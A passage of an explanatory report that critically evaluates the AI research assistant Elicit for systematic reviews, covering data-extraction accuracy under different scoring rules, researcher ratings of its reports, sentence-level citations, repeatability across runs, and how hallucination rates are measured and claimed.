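Scoring rules account for much of the spread in the accuracy figures. Three of the studies published enough detail to be rescored under two common rules. Under the strict rule, only complete, correct answers count as accurate, while under the lenient one, any answer without wrong information counts, even a blank.

| Study | Answers | Complete and correct | Nothing wrong |
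|---|---|---|---|
| Meliante and colleagues | 1,274 | 51.4% | 87.5% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 140 | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 90 | 88.9% | 95.6% |

Under the lenient rule, two of the three match the best figure from Elicit's own tests. So "96% accurate" and "half of the extractions were incomplete" can both be true of the same software, though this doesn't show that Elicit used such a rule. Omissions are also harder to catch than wrong numbers, because a reviewer can check a number against the quotation behind it but has to read the paper to notice what the answer left out.

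The type of variable matters almost as much. Elicit identified the study design correctly in all 50 papers tested by Bianchi and colleagues and Helms Andersen and colleagues combined. It did much worse on treatment effects and on variables specific to the review, partly because of where papers put this information. About two thirds of the errors that only Elicit made in the Copenhagen study involved tables, and Meliante and colleagues also got better results from papers that reported their findings plainly in the main text.

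A score also depends on the reference standard. Hilkenmeier and colleagues scored Elicit at 81.4% against a consensus. Against the single human reviewer's answers, the score could have been as low as 68%.

All four independent studies with a known date used Elicit before the company launched its systematic review product in February 2025. Bianchi and colleagues note that Elicit could not read figures such as flowcharts at the time. In May 2026, Elicit announced that it had released new extraction models and that the software now uses charts, tables and diagrams as well as text. Since tables and figures caused many of the earlier errors, the current version probably performs better than the older studies suggest. It is unclear how much it has improved on effect sizes, because the test behind the 96% figure left them out.

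## Reports, sentence-level citations and what Elicit says about hallucination

Research reports have no answer key, so Elicit asked researchers to rate its reports and compare them with competitors' reports. Elicit published the results in *How we evaluated Elicit Reports* on 4 March 2025, two weeks before it published its first accuracy figures for screening and extraction.

### What 17 researchers thought of the reports

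Elicit paid 17 people with PhDs, in fields from neuroscience to economics, to ask questions in their own areas of expertise. None of them was an active Elicit user at the time. They generated 29 reports with Elicit and 120 with five competitors. Three of the competitors were the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini, which search the web and write up what they find. The other two, Undermind and Ai2 Scholar QA, specialise in academic papers. Elicit had already dropped several other tools, including GPT-4o and Consensus, after they did badly in early rounds.

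The researchers gave each report a mark from 0 (useless) to 10 (very useful):

| Tool | Reports rated | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 29 | 7.3 |
| Undermind | 29 | 6.8 |
| ChatGPT | 28 | 6.1 |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | 26 | 5.4 |
| Perplexity | 26 | 4.6 |
| Gemini | 11 | 3.9 |

They also estimated how much time each tool would save them on a systematic review. The median was 16 hours for Elicit, 12 for Undermind and 6 for ChatGPT. These were guesses, and they ranged from 0 to 960 hours.

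The tools were much closer on accuracy. Each researcher picked the five most important claims in a report and gave a point for a correct claim, half a point for one with minor errors and nothing for one with major errors. Elicit averaged 4.3 out of 5, against 4.2 for both ChatGPT and Ai2 Scholar QA. The researchers then used the same scale to score how well the citations supported those claims. Elicit averaged 3.8, slightly behind Undermind's 4.0.

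Elicit was surprised that it did not score higher on support, since it cites passages and most of the competitors cite whole papers. It suggested that the researchers may have accepted a link to a paper as enough. If so, some of them may not have checked whether the paper backed the claim, which would make the support scores less informative for every tool.

Elicit acknowledges that the sample was small, that payment may have influenced the researchers, and that they had seen its reports improve over several rounds. The researchers also generated the reports themselves, so they knew which tool had written each one. The competitors were versions from early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the tools available now compare.

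### How many claims have good support

In the same post, Elicit said it wanted to find ways to check every claim in a report and expected to do especially well on the less prominent ones. Its next figures on how well claims are supported come from *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5*, a short December 2025 post about a new language model from the AI company Anthropic. In reports written with Opus 4.5, 62% of claims were well supported and 31% were poorly supported. With Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model Elicit had previously rated best for reports, the figures were 54% and 40%.

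Opus also made about 20% fewer claims per report than Sonnet. If Sonnet made 100 claims, 40 of them poorly supported, Opus would make about 80, 25 of them poorly supported. The share of poorly supported claims therefore fell from 40% to almost a third. Elicit does not define "poorly supported" or say who scored the claims. Some of the poorly supported claims may well be true, or reasonable inferences that go a little beyond the source.

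The post also reports that Opus was 96.5% accurate at data extraction, but only 76% of its answers were "accurate, supported, and direct". If both figures cover the same answers, about one in five was accurate but lacked support or did not answer the question directly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate, at 89.4%, but slightly better on support, which Elicit describes as a measure of hallucination.

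In an email to its users, Elicit said it had compared Opus with Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found Opus significantly better at extraction and at writing concise reports "with fewer hallucinations". The published results support the claim about hallucinations only for Sonnet. Elicit had not compared Opus's reports with Gemini's, and it gave no figures for GPT-5.

### How sentence-level citation works

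When it launched its reports, Elicit said that it cites every claim with exact quotes from the source. A reader can use these quotations to check an answer in three steps:

1. Elicit gives an answer, either as a sentence in a report or as a value in a table, such as the number of participants in a trial.
2. It links the answer to one or more passages in the paper. In a table it also adds a short explanation of its reasoning.
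3. The reader clicks on the answer, reads the passage and decides whether it supports what Elicit wrote.

A citation only makes the third step possible. An invented number is easy to catch this way because the linked passage will not contain it, but it is harder to spot a passage that is on the right subject and doesn't support the statement. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, give an example from a summary of several abstracts. According to the summary, one study had found that British family doctors who held their own budgets secured shorter hospital waiting times for their patients. The abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they did. A reader in a hurry could easily look at that abstract and accept the claim.

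A passage can fully support an answer without showing that the answer is complete. Suppose a trial tested three doses of a drug and Elicit lists two of them, each with a correct quotation. Both quotations will pass the check, and the reader will learn about the third dose only by reading more of the paper. The reader also has to read more to check an answer of "not reported", since no quotation can prove that something is absent. This limitation is serious because incomplete answers were far more common than wrong ones when Bianchi and colleagues tested Elicit on randomised trials.

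Elicit says that many AI tools leave reviewers to search the paper for every value they want to check, whereas its own citations put the source one click away, "so verification doesn't offset time savings". A rough calculation supports this for finding wrong values. In the earlier example of a 50-paper review, one person could check all 750 cells in just over four hours, at 20 seconds per cell. Extracting the data by hand would take about 44 hours, using the estimate of 53 minutes per paper that Wang and colleagues cite. But a reviewer who also wants to find omissions has to read the papers, and would lose much of that saving.

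### What happens when someone repeats an extraction

In a 2025 preprint, *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested whether Elicit gives the same answers and quotations twice. They used seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences, whose lead authors were on the team. Elicit gave the team temporary free accounts but did not help design the study.

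For each review, the team chose eight papers for developing the prompts that tell Elicit what to extract. They compared Elicit's answers with the human ones and reworded each prompt up to four times, until Elicit got at least seven of the eight papers right. Of 90 variables, 70 reached that level, 30 of them on the first attempt. The other 20 failed all five attempts and accounted for 43% of the extraction runs.

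The team then ran the 70 successful prompts on eight new papers per review, and only 48 prompts (69%) reached the same level again. Some decline was to be expected, because a prompt can pass a test on eight papers by luck. If Elicit's true accuracy on a variable were 80%, it would get at least seven out of eight right about half the time. A review team that tests its columns on a few papers can therefore expect somewhat worse results on the rest. Lagisz and colleagues recommend validating prompts on papers that were not used to develop them.

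The test was also fairly easy. Many of the variables were yes/no questions, such as whether a paper declared conflicts of interest, and the team left out the numbers needed to calculate effect sizes. For 26 variables, two people had extracted the data independently. They disagreed on 4 of 208 values (1.9%), while Elicit differed from their agreed answers on 22 (10.6%). However, when the team checked Elicit's answers, they found eight human errors in the original data.

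A second person repeated the extraction from a different account, with the same papers and prompts. Then, in May 2025, Elicit made its "high-accuracy" mode the default, so the team ran everything again in June. That makes this run more recent than any of the independent extraction tests with a known date described earlier. The results below cover the 536 values that the team could compare across all three runs:

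| | First run | Second account | High-accuracy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| Same value as first run | | 89% | 77% |
| Same quotation as first run | | 37% or 46% | 10% |
| Same reasoning as first run | | 30% | 0% |
| Values with a quotation missing | 72 | 70 | 2 |

The preprint by Lagisz and colleagues is inconsistent about how many quotations matched between accounts. In the abstract, they write that 46% matched. In the results, they count 200 that matched, 248 that differed and 88 cases with at least one quotation missing, which means 37% matched and 46% differed. They seem to have swapped the figures for matching and differing quotations in either the abstract or the results.

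Most of the values stayed the same between accounts, while many of the quotations changed. The changed quotations may still have been correct, because a paper may give its sample size in the abstract, the methods and a table, and any of these would support the answer. Lagisz and colleagues checked whether the quotations matched, but did not score whether each one supported its value. Anyone who reruns the extraction to audit a review later may see different quotations, so the reviewers need to save the ones they checked.

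The last row of the table illustrates that an answer with a citation isn't necessarily correct. In the high-accuracy mode, missing quotations almost disappeared, but accuracy fell slightly. The drop was just short of statistical significance, and the team had tuned its prompts on the older version, which put the newer one at a disadvantage.

Many of Elicit's mistakes came from misreading real text. It often took a statement about ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered a protocol. In one case it took the fact that two authors had screened the papers as evidence that the paper had a statement of author contributions. A reader who checked these passages would find real sentences, and would notice the error only if they remembered exactly what the column was supposed to record. The team also saw Elicit report conflict-of-interest statements in papers that had none. They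 considered these likely hallucinations but did not count them. They recommend using Elicit as a second extractor alongside a person, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements.

### What Elicit has said about hallucination

Elicit's most detailed public work on hallucination is *Factored Verification*, a 2023 paper by staff members George and Stuhlmüller. They call a claim hallucinated if the source material given to the model does not support it, even if the claim is true and supported elsewhere. To detect such claims, they had a language model split a summary into claims and estimate how likely each one was to be correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole summary is correct. If a summary makes ten claims and each is 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%.

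George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 questions from Elicit's users and had four language models summarise eight abstracts for each. GPT-4 checked every cited sentence against the abstracts it cited. The two researchers went through about a hundred of these verdicts themselves. They agreed whenever GPT-4 had accepted a claim, but only 66% of the time when it had rejected one, so they reduced the hallucination counts by a third. They also had the models revise their summaries in response to the criticisms:

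| Model | Hallucinations per summary | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

The revision may have helped less than this suggests, because the models revised their summaries to satisfy the same kind of check that was then used to count the remaining errors. All four models are long out of date, so the rates don't apply to Elicit today, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. The models exaggerated findings, confused a study's purpose with its results, and implied links between unrelated findings. George and Stuhlmüller thought they would have missed many of these errors without GPT-4's criticisms, and advised caution wherever accuracy matters.

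Elicit still tells users to check its work. Its help page on research reports lists reviewing the result as a step, and its May 2026 announcement says that PRISMA 2020 requires reviewers to verify every extracted value.

In that announcement, Elicit also made its strongest claim about hallucination. It cited a preprint of a randomised noninferiority trial with 5,100 data points and said that "Elicit's 1.0% hallucination rate" matched that of experienced human reviewers. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method performs no worse than the usual one, within a margin chosen in advance. Elicit does not give the margin or the human reviewers' rate. It also does not name the trial or its authors in the text, and the claim has not been traced to its source.

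A likely candidate is a February 2026 preprint, which IntuitionLabs' *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026) describes briefly. IntuitionLabs is a consulting firm for the drug industry and warns that its articles may contain AI-generated text. According to the guide, the preprint compared people who extracted data with Elicit's help to people who worked alone, using 50 randomised trials of treatments for chronic diseases. Those using Elicit were 24.82 minutes faster on average (95% confidence interval 18.80 to 30.84), although they reported their own times.

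The two descriptions may refer to the same study. Both involve a preprint that compares Elicit with human extraction, and 5,100 data points would be exactly 102 for each of the 50 trials. But IntuitionLabs does not mention a hallucination rate, a noninferiority design or the number of data points, so the match isn't certain. It is also unclear who funded the study.

If it is the same study, the 1.0% probably describes people working with Elicit, who could have removed invented values before anyone counted them. That would be good news for reviewers who work this way, but the figure would not measure how often the software hallucinates on its own. Elicit's phrase "Elicit's 1.0% hallucination rate" suggests that the figure is for the software alone.

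The hallucination rate also depends on what researchers count as a hallucination and what they divide by. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, a study of a different system, counted a hallucination whenever the model filled in a field that the source paper had left unreported, then divided by all 38 fields. One invented value therefore gives a rate of 2.6%, but if the source paper had left only five fields unreported, dividing by those five would give 20%. Similarly, Elicit's false positives in the fisheries test by Spillias and colleagues were 27% of all paper-question pairs but nearly 100% of the pairs that the human readers considered unanswerable.
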